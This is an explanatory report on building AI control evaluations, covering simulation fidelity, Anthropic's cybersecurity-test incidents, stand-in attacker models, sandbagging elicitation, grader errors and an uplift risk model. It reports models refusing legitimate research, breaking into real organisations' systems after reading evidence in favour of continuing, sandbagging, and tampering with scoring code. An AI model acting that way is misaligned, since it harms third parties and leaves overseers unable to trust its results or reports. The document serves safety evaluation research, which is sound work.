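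The study found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of runs, but human reviewers judged every flagged run they sampled to be a false alarm. Refusals were a bigger practical problem. Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often declined research they found inappropriate, and a run in which the attacker refuses to take part doesn't test the safeguards. The evaluator caused some of these refusals. It was instructed to look for misalignment, and it sometimes turned a harmless task, such as improving a model's mathematics, into one about teaching models to solve pupils' homework. But AISI's staff also saw refusals in their real work, such as when Sonnet 4.5 declined to help format the descriptions of the study's scenarios.

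### How much fidelity a decision requires

Souly and colleagues did not set a minimum standard for realism. Engineers in other fields decide how closely a simulation must match reality based on the decision it will inform.

Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain ASME V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for computer models of medical devices. The developer first states the question and the model's exact role in answering it. Two judgements then determine the "model risk": how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. A higher model risk requires stronger evidence that the model is credible. Part of that evidence is validation, which requires comparing the model's output with measurements from something real. Viceconti and colleagues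 add that a more complex model isn't necessarily more credible, since it usually needs more inputs, some of which may be very uncertain.

In *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, Park and Lee (2026) applied the standard to a simulation of the metal plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs. They considered two uses in which an error would have the same consequences for patients. They required the simulation to agree with laboratory bending tests to within 5% if it would be the only evidence for a design change, but accepted 10% if it would supplement physical tests of a new shape. The largest error they measured was 4.74%.

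NASA uses a similar scheme, but the two are not independent, since NASA's handbook notes that V&V 40 borrowed several concepts from NASA's work. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) includes a grid with five levels each for the consequences of a decision and the simulation's influence on it. The highest level of influence, "controlling", means no other information is available. A simulation with controlling influence on a decision whose consequences are moderate or worse is a clear candidate for all of the standard's requirements. If the consequences are catastrophic but the simulation adds little to ample evidence from the real system, managers may decide how much of the standard to apply.

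The invented company would be near the worst corner of this grid. A successful attack could expose its most valuable models, and the control evaluation is its only direct evidence of how the safeguards handle deliberate sabotage. The company could lower the demands on the test by cutting the agent's permissions, which would limit the consequences of an attack, or by finding other evidence.

NASA also grades how well engineers have validated a simulation, on a scale from 0 to 4. The right-hand column below adapts the levels to control evaluations and is not part of NASA's standard.

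| Level | NASA's requirement, in brief | Possible equivalent for a test environment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Nobody has compared the environment with anything |
| 1 | The concept is sound and addresses the problem | Staff who know the deployment agree that the environment has the right parts |
| 2 | Key results match data from a sufficiently similar system | Honest test sessions match logs of a similar agent elsewhere |
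| 3 | Key results match the real system in a representative environment | Honest test sessions match the company's own agent and safeguards in a trial installation |
| 4 | All results match the real system in its real environment, over its full range of operation | Honest test sessions match logs of the live deployment, including its most sensitive work |

AISI's comparison of ordinary tasks would be roughly at level 2. It used logs of the real Claude Code, but from AISI's offices, not from inside Anthropic. It also checked only whether models could recognise the simulation, not whether a monitor would raise the same alerts in both settings.

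Even level 4 would cover only honest work. A company can compare task length, false alarm rate and human review speed in the test environment with those in its live systems. It can't safely do the same for the attack success rate, the most important output of a control evaluation, because it would have to run the attacks for real. Engineers testing a bone plate don't have this problem, because they can put the plate in a press and bend it.

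### When a simulation is connected to real systems

Models could recognise some of AISI's simulations. The Anthropic cybersecurity tests mentioned earlier had the opposite problem, because models treated real systems as simulated ones. Anthropic started looking for such cases in July 2026, after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face.

In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access but set no limits on where it could search. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments, had left the internet connection open. Neither company noticed until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 old test runs and found that models had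 broken into three organisations' systems.

That review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it in August, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. All four incidents happened in environments from the same supplier, in runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours.

The models had plenty of evidence that their surroundings were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but carried on in most of Anthropic's later re-runs from similar points. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems ran it. One belonged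 to a security company the model had not known about. A closed simulation leaves out this kind of spreading damage, since its designers would have had no reason to include that company.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, but it withdrew much of that defence in its September assessment. It concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task, and that it had relied too heavily on what they claimed to believe. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic suggests this may be because many of its training environments are simulations, which could make its models inclined to assume they are in one when they are unsure.

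The more realistic a test is, the harder it is for a model to notice that it has left the test. Anthropic made this point in July, when it noted that such exercises often include realistic details and that a realistic target is not clearly a real one. Telling a model that everything around it is simulated is therefore a poor substitute for cutting the test's connection to real systems, and may encourage the model to be reckless if that connection is still open.

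Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation, with another model simulating the environment. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the two newer models took such an action, they had correctly said that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often the conditions for such behaviour arise in real use.

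Anthropic lists several simple precautions that might have prevented the original incidents: checking every route to the internet before a test begins, watching the logs while it runs, and telling the model which systems are in scope. It has since added monitors that halt a run when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet, and set security requirements for outside suppliers. A control evaluation needs these precautions at least as much, because its attacker is instructed to do harm.

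Isolation can make a test less realistic, however. If the deployed agent can use the internet and the test agent can't, the test leaves out every attack that depends on internet access and makes the safeguards look better than they are. If testers keep the connection, the agent may take unauthorised actions outside the test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate AISI test in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The invented company can cut the connection without making its test less realistic, because its specification already bars the agent from the internet.

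## Choosing a model to stand in for the deployed one

The invented company now has a test environment and needs a model to play the attacker. Its own coding agent is the obvious candidate, but developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and the models seldom attempt sabotage unprompted. In Google DeepMind's scheming tests, Gemini models misbehaved 2–3% of the time. At that rate, the company would need roughly 3,300 to 5,000 runs to collect 100 attacks, and many of those might be weak.

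Testers therefore use a stand-in model that attacks on every run. They then have to show that it attacks at least as well as the deployed agent would.

### What the stand-in's success rate measures

The risk on any one occasion is P(attempt) × P(success | attempt), and a control evaluation sets the first factor to 1. Success here means that the attack gets past the safeguards and causes the harm named in the specification. Since the deployed agent's real P(attempt) can't be greater than 1, its risk can't be greater than its success rate when it does attack:

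P(harm) ≤ P(agent succeeds | attempt).

The test, however, measures the stand-in's success rate and not the agent's. The company can use that figure as a conservative estimate of the agent's risk only if

P(stand-in succeeds | attempt) ≥ P(agent succeeds | attempt).

The test does not guarantee this. A stand-in's result is a lower bound on what a hostile model could achieve, because a more capable model, or the same model with better preparation, might succeed more often. Suppose the stand-in succeeds in 2% of its attacks but the deployed agent would succeed in 20%. If the agent attacked on more than 10% of its opportunities, the real risk would exceed the 2% the company reported.

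*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) makes a similar point about capability tests. Varying only the prompt gives a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers are less likely to underestimate the model if they also alter its weights or internal activity.

The deployed agent won't attack on request, so the company can't check the condition directly and has to compare the two models on related skills, such as finding flaws in unfamiliar code or finishing long programming tasks. If the stand-in sandbags, or deliberately holds back, during the attacks, the safeguards look stronger than they are. Sandbagging by the deployed agent during the comparison makes a weaker stand-in look like its equal. The company therefore has to elicit the full ability of both models.

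### Six kinds of stand-in

In the last column of this table, "too low" means that the test understates the risk and the safeguards look better than they are.

| Stand-in | What it captures | What it misses | Likely error in the risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The deployed model, instructed to attack | The agent's actual skills and knowledge | It may refuse, or attack half-heartedly | Too low |
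| The deployed model without refusal training | The same skills, with few refusals | A model that complies may still not do its best | Too low, but usually by less |
| The deployed model, fine-tuned towards the harmful aim | A practised and willing attacker | Training may miss the best attacks, or teach skills the agent lacks | Too high if the training works, too low if it fails |
| An earlier checkpoint or predecessor | Similar training, often with fewer restrictions | The newest skills | Too low, unless the two models are very close |
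| A stronger model | A margin of extra ability | Any particular skill at which the agent is better | Too high |
| Human experts | Inventiveness and real intent | An agent's speed, output and recall | Too low for agents that outperform people, too high for weaker ones |

Instructing the deployed model takes the least effort, but the model may decline to take part, as Claude models did for AISI. An instruction may also affect the model only superficially. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) compared a model told to underperform with one trained to do so. When both were then trained to do well on a programming test, the instructed model returned to normal within 100 training steps, while the other kept underperforming for more than 500. Adding examples to the instructions made the underperformance last longer on that test but not on another. Underperforming is different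 from attacking, but an instructed attacker might similarly stop pursuing its goal during a long task. Instructions can also make the estimate too high if they include a clever plan that the agent would never have devised.

An earlier checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training ended, can be a good substitute if little has changed since. A model from the previous generation is riskier, because the company usually deploys the new model for abilities the old one lacked.

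A stronger model would be the safest stand-in, but a developer has no model stronger than its best internal agent, so this option is mainly useful for smaller, cheaper agents. Even then, the stand-in has to be stronger at the attack being tested. A model with higher general scores might have less information about the company's code than an agent that has worked on it for months.

Human experts can invent attacks that no current model would think of, and they don't need persuading to try. But they are slow and expensive, so the company gets few attacks from them. A monitor that has learned what the agent's changes normally look like may also flag a person's work because its style is different, which would make the safeguards look better than they are. Experts may be more useful for planning attacks that a model then carries out.

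The company can test several stand-ins and keep the highest success rate, because each one gives a lower bound on what the best attacker could do.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of its own model

In 2025, OpenAI built the third kind of stand-in in the table before it released gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. It wanted to know how dangerous the model could become in a skilled attacker's hands. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed an attacker with strong technical knowledge and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The study measured capability and did not test safeguards, but a control evaluation needs the same kind of worst-case model.

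Wallace and colleagues started from a near-final checkpoint and used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on a general science test held steady. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in cybersecurity, on 264 hacking challenges.

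On one set of questions about biological threats, the ordinary model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the biology training, the worst-case model beat the approximate human expert score of 20%. A company that had tested only the ordinary model would have learned nothing about this ability. Some of the gain came from the model no longer refusing and some from new skill. The worst-case model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

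In cybersecurity, the training improved performance on professional-level challenges only within the margin of error, and every model failed every simulated network attack unless it got hints. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on successful examples and letting the model choose among several possible next steps, but no method added more than four percentage points. The ordinary model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly and giving up on promising approaches.

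A flat result like this one is hard to interpret. The model may have had no further capability, or the training may have been too weak to elicit it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum because their training data was limited and their agent software simple. The number of attempts also matters. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many failures might be acceptable to an attacker working offline, but not to one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. A stand-in with unlimited attempts can therefore be a much stronger attacker than the real agent, and one with a single attempt may be weaker.

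### How well evaluators can bring out hidden ability

Researchers study elicitation by building models with known hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password. Researchers can use the password to measure a model's full ability, then try to recover that ability without the password and see how close they get. The paper's main recovery method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers.

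Training on demonstrations took surprisingly little data. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Reinforcement learning also worked in many cases, but less reliably, because it can strengthen only what the model already tries. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model seldom produced a correct solution to reward.

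The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model on a weaker model's answers, it outperformed the weaker model but often stayed far below its own true level. They noted that this weakened the conclusions of a 2024 Anthropic evaluation that tried to elicit dangerous capabilities from Claude 3 with demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A company that uses an old model to teach its stand-in how to attack has the same problem, because the stand-in may still attack less well than it could.

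In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, the testers did not. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three innocent ones, and trained odd habits into two of the innocent models to cause false alarms. A second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging.

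In the first 160 person-hours, without permission to train the models, the evaluators classified one of the five correctly. They said they were confident that only one model was fit to deploy, but that model was a sandbagger. They were also 95% confident that another model was sandbagging, when it was a padded copy of the weak model they had as a trusted reference, though the game's rules rewarded confident answers. Varying the prompt misled them, because models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved as much as those that were. With another 80 hours and permission to train, they classified two of the five correctly.

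Taylor and colleagues had much more success at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task brought out the full hidden performance of both sandbagging models on that task. The evaluators missed one of the two because they ran out of time to train it on the task where it was underperforming, and the researchers confirmed only afterwards that the training would have worked. Models that weren't sandbagging sometimes improved too, so the method is a poor detector. That weakness is acceptable to a company preparing a stand-in, because it wants the model's best performance and doesn't need to know why the model did worse before.

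In that study, training the sandbagging models not to refuse didn't improve their performance, and their scores on most tasks fell, so removing refusals doesn't ensure that a model does its best. When a model underperformed on only one kind of task, training it on other tasks didn't restore its performance on that kind. The company should therefore train its stand-in on attacks in the test environment, rather than assume that practice at ordinary programming will be enough.

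Fine-tuning can also raise a model's performance by more than the model was hiding. For one of the sandbagging models, the password restored 13 percentage points on a set of hacking tasks, but fine-tuning added about 35. In a stand-in, this excess makes the risk estimate too high, which is safer than making it too low.

### What the 2026 studies add

Jang and colleagues found that researchers can train a model to resist reinforcement learning. Their coding model passed about 65% of test cases normally and about 20% when it was underperforming, and reinforcement learning barely changed the lower figure. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples from a smaller model restored normal performance in about 100 steps. On a biology test, ten steps of fine-tuning raised accuracy from 80% to 98%. A developer that relies on reinforcement learning alone, as OpenAI mostly did with gpt-oss, might therefore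 mistake a resisting model for an incapable one, though nothing suggests that this happened with gpt-oss.

Good demonstrations may not exist for the hardest tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues had warned that fine-tuning may become unreliable once a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write the demonstrations. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (ICML 2026) tested a partial solution on mathematics, science and programming problems. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's demonstrations broke the models' habit of underperforming, and reinforcement learning then brought out the rest of their ability. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit flaws in the grading instead. The combination worked only when the model could not distinguish training from deployment, because otherwise it could perform well in training and go back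 to sandbagging afterwards.

Le and colleagues avoided retraining altogether. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. They compared these lists when a model was answering honestly and when it was sandbagging, and took the average difference as a direction, v. They then adjusted the model's internal state h as it worked:

h → h − (h · v)v + t*v.

The subtraction removes the state's current position along v, and the last term replaces it with t*, the position typical of honest answers. In eleven password-locked models, this recovered 94–101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction v.

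The method needs examples of the model answering honestly. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues obtained these by supplying the password, which nobody would have for a real sandbagging model. They list a few honest examples as another possible source, but an evaluator would first have to know that those were honest. The method also recovered only 44% of the gap in one model built by another research group, and it failed on models with a more robust kind of suppression. Fine-tuning remains the standard approach. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) describes it as the most widely adopted method and a strong one.

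A weakness of all these studies is that the researchers created the sandbagging themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues both caution that a model which underperforms for its own reasons might be harder to elicit. The tasks also had answers that a grader could check. Sabotaging a large codebase while being monitored is longer and more open-ended, so success at eliciting exam answers is only indirect evidence that the same methods would produce the best possible saboteur.

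### Reusing one model's results for another

A full round of elicitation and attacks takes weeks, and companies release models often, so they have an incentive to apply one model's results to another. OpenAI used results from its o3 model this way when it assessed gpt-oss. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. A version of gpt-oss fine-tuned to represent the worst case scored below o3 on nearly every internal test, but one point above it on one biology test. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and agreed that the fine-tuned model had not reached High.

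This comparison was fairly safe because OpenAI had put most of its effort into eliciting gpt-oss, the model it needed to be less capable. Even if o3 had been hiding some of its ability, the worst-case gpt-oss would still have scored below a level that the company had already judged acceptable. In a control evaluation, a company needs the deployed agent to be no more capable than the stand-in, so it must elicit the deployed agent most thoroughly. It could easily do the opposite, because its testers spend weeks preparing the stand-in.

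The European Union has written rules for this kind of reuse into its voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model" with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
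- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, including in the models' propensities or safety measures, that would materially raise the risk.

The reference model must have been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the EU published the chapter. The developer must also know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the company can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safety measures to the others, it may not have to repeat all the work. A model that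 qualifies is exempt from the code's requirement for independent external evaluation.

The exemption for older models is generous, because a model can become a reference without anyone having completed the full assessment. The benchmark condition also depends on the quality of elicitation, since a new model that sandbagged would appear no more capable than the old one. The code partly addresses this by requiring developers to add a safety margin for measurement error, use state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises sandbagging, and give evaluators a version with the fewest safety measures where appropriate. These details matter more now that the EU's AI Office has enforcement powers over general-purpose models, effective August 2 according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

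If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to carry out the assessments it skipped. That would be too slow for the hypothetical company, whose deployment lasts only six months. The code also compares models, whereas the result of a control evaluation applies to a model with particular safeguards and permissions. To reuse a result, the company would have to keep all of these the same.

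Suppose the company replaces its agent after two months with a smaller, cheaper model from the same family. Under its specification, the safety claim lapses when the model changes, so the company needs a new safety case, but it may not need new attacks. If the safeguards and permissions are unchanged, and the smaller model scores no higher than the original stand-in on any relevant skill after thorough elicitation, the old attack success rate remains a reasonable conservative estimate. If the company upgrades to a more capable successor, the old rate is only a lower bound, and the company has to prepare a stronger stand-in and run the attacks again.

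## Running the test and turning its results into a risk estimate

The invented company can now let its stand-in model attack in the test environment while the stored version of the safeguards is running. Besides the red team, the test needs defenders (a "blue team") to operate the safeguards and scorers to decide whether each run ended in the specified harm. The company then has to turn the count of successful attacks into a risk estimate.

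### Attackers, defenders and scorers

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach to stress tests, in which a red team tries to show that an assumption behind a safety argument is false. The paper treats a control evaluation as an extension of the red teaming that companies already do against misuse, with the model as the attacker instead of a malicious user.

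The red team may choose anything the claim leaves unspecified. For example, if the company claims its monitor catches harmful changes but doesn't say in which parts of the codebase, the red team can focus on the part where the monitor does worst. If the red team finds a failure, the company has to repair the safeguards or show that the safety case holds anyway.

The people who built the safeguards should not also attack them, because they would probably overlook the same weaknesses twice. Shah and colleagues suggest using a separate internal team or outside partners. They give an example from image recognition. Researchers presented a group of similar defences against deliberately misleading images at a 2018 conference, and within a few months another team had fully defeated six of seven such defences and partly defeated the seventh.

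Independent attackers may still lack a reason to try hard. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) points out that employees who own shares in the company may not want to delay a launch, and that anyone can get bored after weeks of failure. It suggests hiring skilled contractors who own no shares in the developer, paying them a wage plus a bonus for success, and dropping those who do much worse than their peers. It also suggests a public competition that pays only for results. Many of these recommendations come from UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. A stand-in model's effort depends on elicitation rather than pay, but the people who direct the model still need a bonus.

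Real attackers may also put in far more effort than a red team can. Shah and colleagues would compensate by giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards or by loosening their thresholds. In the running example, the company could raise the score at which a change needs human approval, so that fewer attacks reach a person. The measured success rate would then be higher than the real one, which suits a conservative estimate. But it is hard to know whether this advantage makes up for attacks the red team never thought of.

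The defenders should keep the safeguards fixed during each round of testing. If they repair a weakness halfway through, the earlier attacks will have tested safeguards that no longer exist, and the later ones will test safeguards adjusted to this particular red team. The company should make its repairs after the round ends and then start another with new attacks. The scorers also need some runs in which the agent works honestly, so that they can count false alarms, because a monitor that flagged everything would stop every attack but be useless.

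Shah and colleagues acknowledge that even a well-run test is better at revealing weaknesses than at ruling them out. They also say the methods for turning stress-test results into a number that could settle a deployment decision are underdeveloped.

### Errors by automated graders

Agent transcripts can run to dozens of pages, so testers often have a language model grade them. The grader can raise a false alarm, by marking a stopped attack as a success, or it can miss a real success. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how these errors distort a measured rate. Their formula concerns correct and incorrect answers, but it works equally well for attacks. Let θ be the true share of attacks that succeed, q₁ the share of successes that the grader recognises, and q₀ the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failed. On average,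 the grader will report a success rate of

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Suppose 2% of attacks succeed, and the grader misses 10% of the successes and raises a false alarm on 5% of the failures. It will report 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. When successes are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can outnumber them. Testers who know the grader's error rates can recover the true figure with

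θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

which here gives 0.017 / 0.85 = 2%.

An inflated rate at least errs on the side of caution. People can make a more dangerous error if they check every run that the grader marked as a success, discard the false alarms, and stop there. This removes the upward error but leaves the misses, so the company would report 1.8% instead of 2%, or 1% if the grader missed half of all successes. Reviewers therefore also have to read a sample of the runs that the grader did not flag.

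Lee and colleagues estimate the grader's error rates from a separate set of examples that people have labelled. A company with good safeguards may have only a handful of successful attacks to label, too few to estimate how often the grader misses one. It could produce more by running attacks with the safeguards turned off, but these may look different from attacks that got past a monitor. Uncertainty about the error rates also widens the margin of error on the final result.

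The error rates may change when testers switch to a different attacker. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures a grader's quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, the denominator of the correction. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. The smaller J is, the more the correction magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates. On one set of biology questions, a grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to two models produced a confident but incorrect ranking.

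Lee and colleagues showed that the correction still works when the test material changes, but only if the grader's mistakes depend solely on whether an answer is right. Fiedler's results suggest that this condition often can't be assumed. A company that tries several stand-ins should check its grader on each one.

### Runs that fail for irrelevant reasons

A run doesn't test the safeguards if the stand-in refused to attack or a broken tool stopped it, even if the run was scored correctly. Suppose 6 of 200 runs end in a successful attack, a rate of 3%. If the stand-in refused in 60 runs and a tool broke in another 20, only 120 runs tested the safeguards, and the success rate among those is 5%.

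Runs in which the stand-in makes a careless mistake are harder to classify. The company can exclude these too for a conservative estimate, since the deployed agent might be more careful. It should write its exclusion rules before the test, because people who already know the result can find reasons to drop an inconvenient run.

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts of nine models attempting 71 cybersecurity exercises. One model refused in about 30% of its attempts, mostly by repeatedly submitting an apology as its answer. AISI concluded that it could not tell whether the model was able to solve those tasks. Other models gave up less obviously, by declaring a task impossible or asking the user for help.

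These runs are easy to miss. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, searched transcripts for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but some models refused without using any of them. Scans by a language model can also miss runs. In AISI's study, a language model scanned a small sample of tasks and flagged almost nothing from one of the newest models, while a keyword search found usage-policy warnings in 31% of that model's transcripts. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading some transcripts by hand before building a scanner, including runs that narrowly passed or failed, runs that hit a limit, and successes that took suspiciously few steps.

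*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects faults of this kind from published evaluations. Some make an agent look more capable than it is, and others less. In a control evaluation the agent is the attacker, so overrating it makes the safeguards look weaker than they are, and underrating it makes them look stronger.

| Fault | Example from Kirgis and colleagues | Likely error in the risk estimate |
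|---|---|---|
| The agent tampers with the scoring | Agents changed evaluation code so that it reported success regardless | Too high |
| The agent finds a shortcut that exists only in the test | Agents copied answers from online descriptions of the exercises | Too high |
| Tools fail | Tool errors accounted for upwards of half of failed tasks in many evaluations | Too low |
| The scoring rejects good work | A bug caused a 16% underestimate of one model's performance | Too low |
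| The agent deliberately underperforms | OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly | Too low |

Kirgis and colleagues also examined τ-Bench Airline, which tests agents on handling requests from an airline's customers. They found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks, including answer keys that contradicted the airline's stated policy. After they removed the flawed tasks, the estimated rate at which agents solve the same task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 models. Some of this increase is due to their method, because they first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed. Still, they checked the flawed tasks by hand, and anyone who relied on the original scores would have badly underrated the agents.

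Two language models that searched for the same errors found 92% and 96% of the flawed tasks, but about a third of one model's flags and a quarter of the other's were wrong. Human judgement was also an imperfect standard. Another research group had checked the same test by hand, and the two groups agreed on only 41 of the 50 tasks.

For rare and serious events, Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to focus on avoiding misses, since people can easily check a small number of flagged runs. This advice suits a control evaluation, where one overlooked success among a few hundred runs could change the decision.

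### A published route from red teaming to a risk figure

Clymer and colleagues observe that safeguard test results are often hard to connect to real decisions. In a 2025 safety case, they show how to connect them for a hypothetical company whose public AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The company claims that the assistant, with its safeguards, adds no more than a stated amount of expected harm.

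Specialists first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the route to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards don't see these requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the company can substitute milder ones, provided it can justify the substitution.

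Red-team members then try to get the requests answered. A grader scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the unprotected model's. The scores produce a curve for each member that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given amount of time. Members can start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker may not be able to do, so the curves are conservative in this respect. The company combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the time the red team spent.

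Some safeguards, such as account bans, would disrupt this test. Repeatedly banning red-team members' accounts would leave them less time to look for weaknesses. Instead, the company tells them when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their time. A separate red team tests the bans to determine how large the penalty should be.

Security updates need a different adjustment. In the example, the company updates its safeguards every 24 hours to block newly discovered attacks. A red-team member with a working attack could fulfil every request before the next update, but the specialists judge that a real novice could benefit from at most three answers a day. So during the test, the company updates the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

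The company in the running example could test its human reviewers separately in a similar way. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of attacks in the main test, and reviewers reject 95% of flagged attacks in their own test. Together they stop 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5% of attacks, so 14.5% succeed. The reviewers' test has to use attacks that the monitor flagged, because people may find these easier or harder to recognise than attacks in general.

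### The uplift model

Clymer and colleagues convert the red team's curves into a risk figure with an "uplift model", where uplift is the harm that the assistant adds to what would have happened without it. They compare a world with no assistant ("none"), an assistant without safeguards ("pre") and an assistant with safeguards ("post"):

U = R(post) − R(none).

U is the uplift, and R is the expected harm per year. For any of these situations, x,

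R(x) = a × D × ∫ pₓ(t) f(t) dt,

where:

- a is the expected number of attempts per year;
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt;
- t is the time an actor puts into an attempt;
- f(t) is the probability density of that time, which describes how long actors persist;
- pₓ(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds in situation x if the actor puts in time t.

The safeguards enter through another equation:

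p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

Here r is the total number of requests an actor has had fulfilled, Q is the number they can make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the total extra time, in days, they need to get r requests past the safeguards. An actor with r fulfilled requests has the same chance of success as without safeguards, but needs E(r) more days to reach that number.

The paper's formula for R(none) mistakenly uses p_pre where the definitions call for p_none. Using p_pre would mean subtracting the risk posed by an unprotected assistant, so the uplift would never be positive.

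For an invented example, suppose an attempt requires 100 requests and an actor makes 10 a day. Without safeguards, this takes r/Q = 10 days. The safeguards add E(100) = 20 days, for a total of 30. The chance of success is zero until the actor has fulfilled all 100 requests and 20% afterwards. If 60% of actors persist for at least 10 days and 15% for at least 30, the chance of success per attempt is

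- 0.60 × 0.20 = 12% without safeguards;
- 0.15 × 0.20 = 3% with safeguards.

The safeguards reduce the risk by three quarters, although anyone who persists for 30 days has the same chance of success as before. If 1% of attempts would succeed without the assistant, the uplift is two percentage points per attempt. With 10 attempts a year and $50 million of damage from each success, U is 10 × $50 million × 0.02 = $10 million a year. The misprinted formula would give 3% − 12% = −9 percentage points per attempt, which would wrongly imply that releasing the assistant makes the public safer.

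The red team supplies only E(r). Specialists estimate the other quantities, partly from tests of the model's capabilities, and their estimates can matter as much as the red team's results. If 30% of actors, rather than 15%, persisted for 30 days, the chance of success with safeguards would double to 6% with the same red-team results. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say that some of its assumptions are false, but that developers can make all of them conservative. One assumption is that attempts are independent, which would fail if an actor who found a way past the safeguards shared it with others.

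### Responding within one month

Because somebody might find and share such a method after launch, the company in the safety case keeps testing throughout the deployment. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below its threshold. If later tests predict that the risk will exceed the threshold, the company has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

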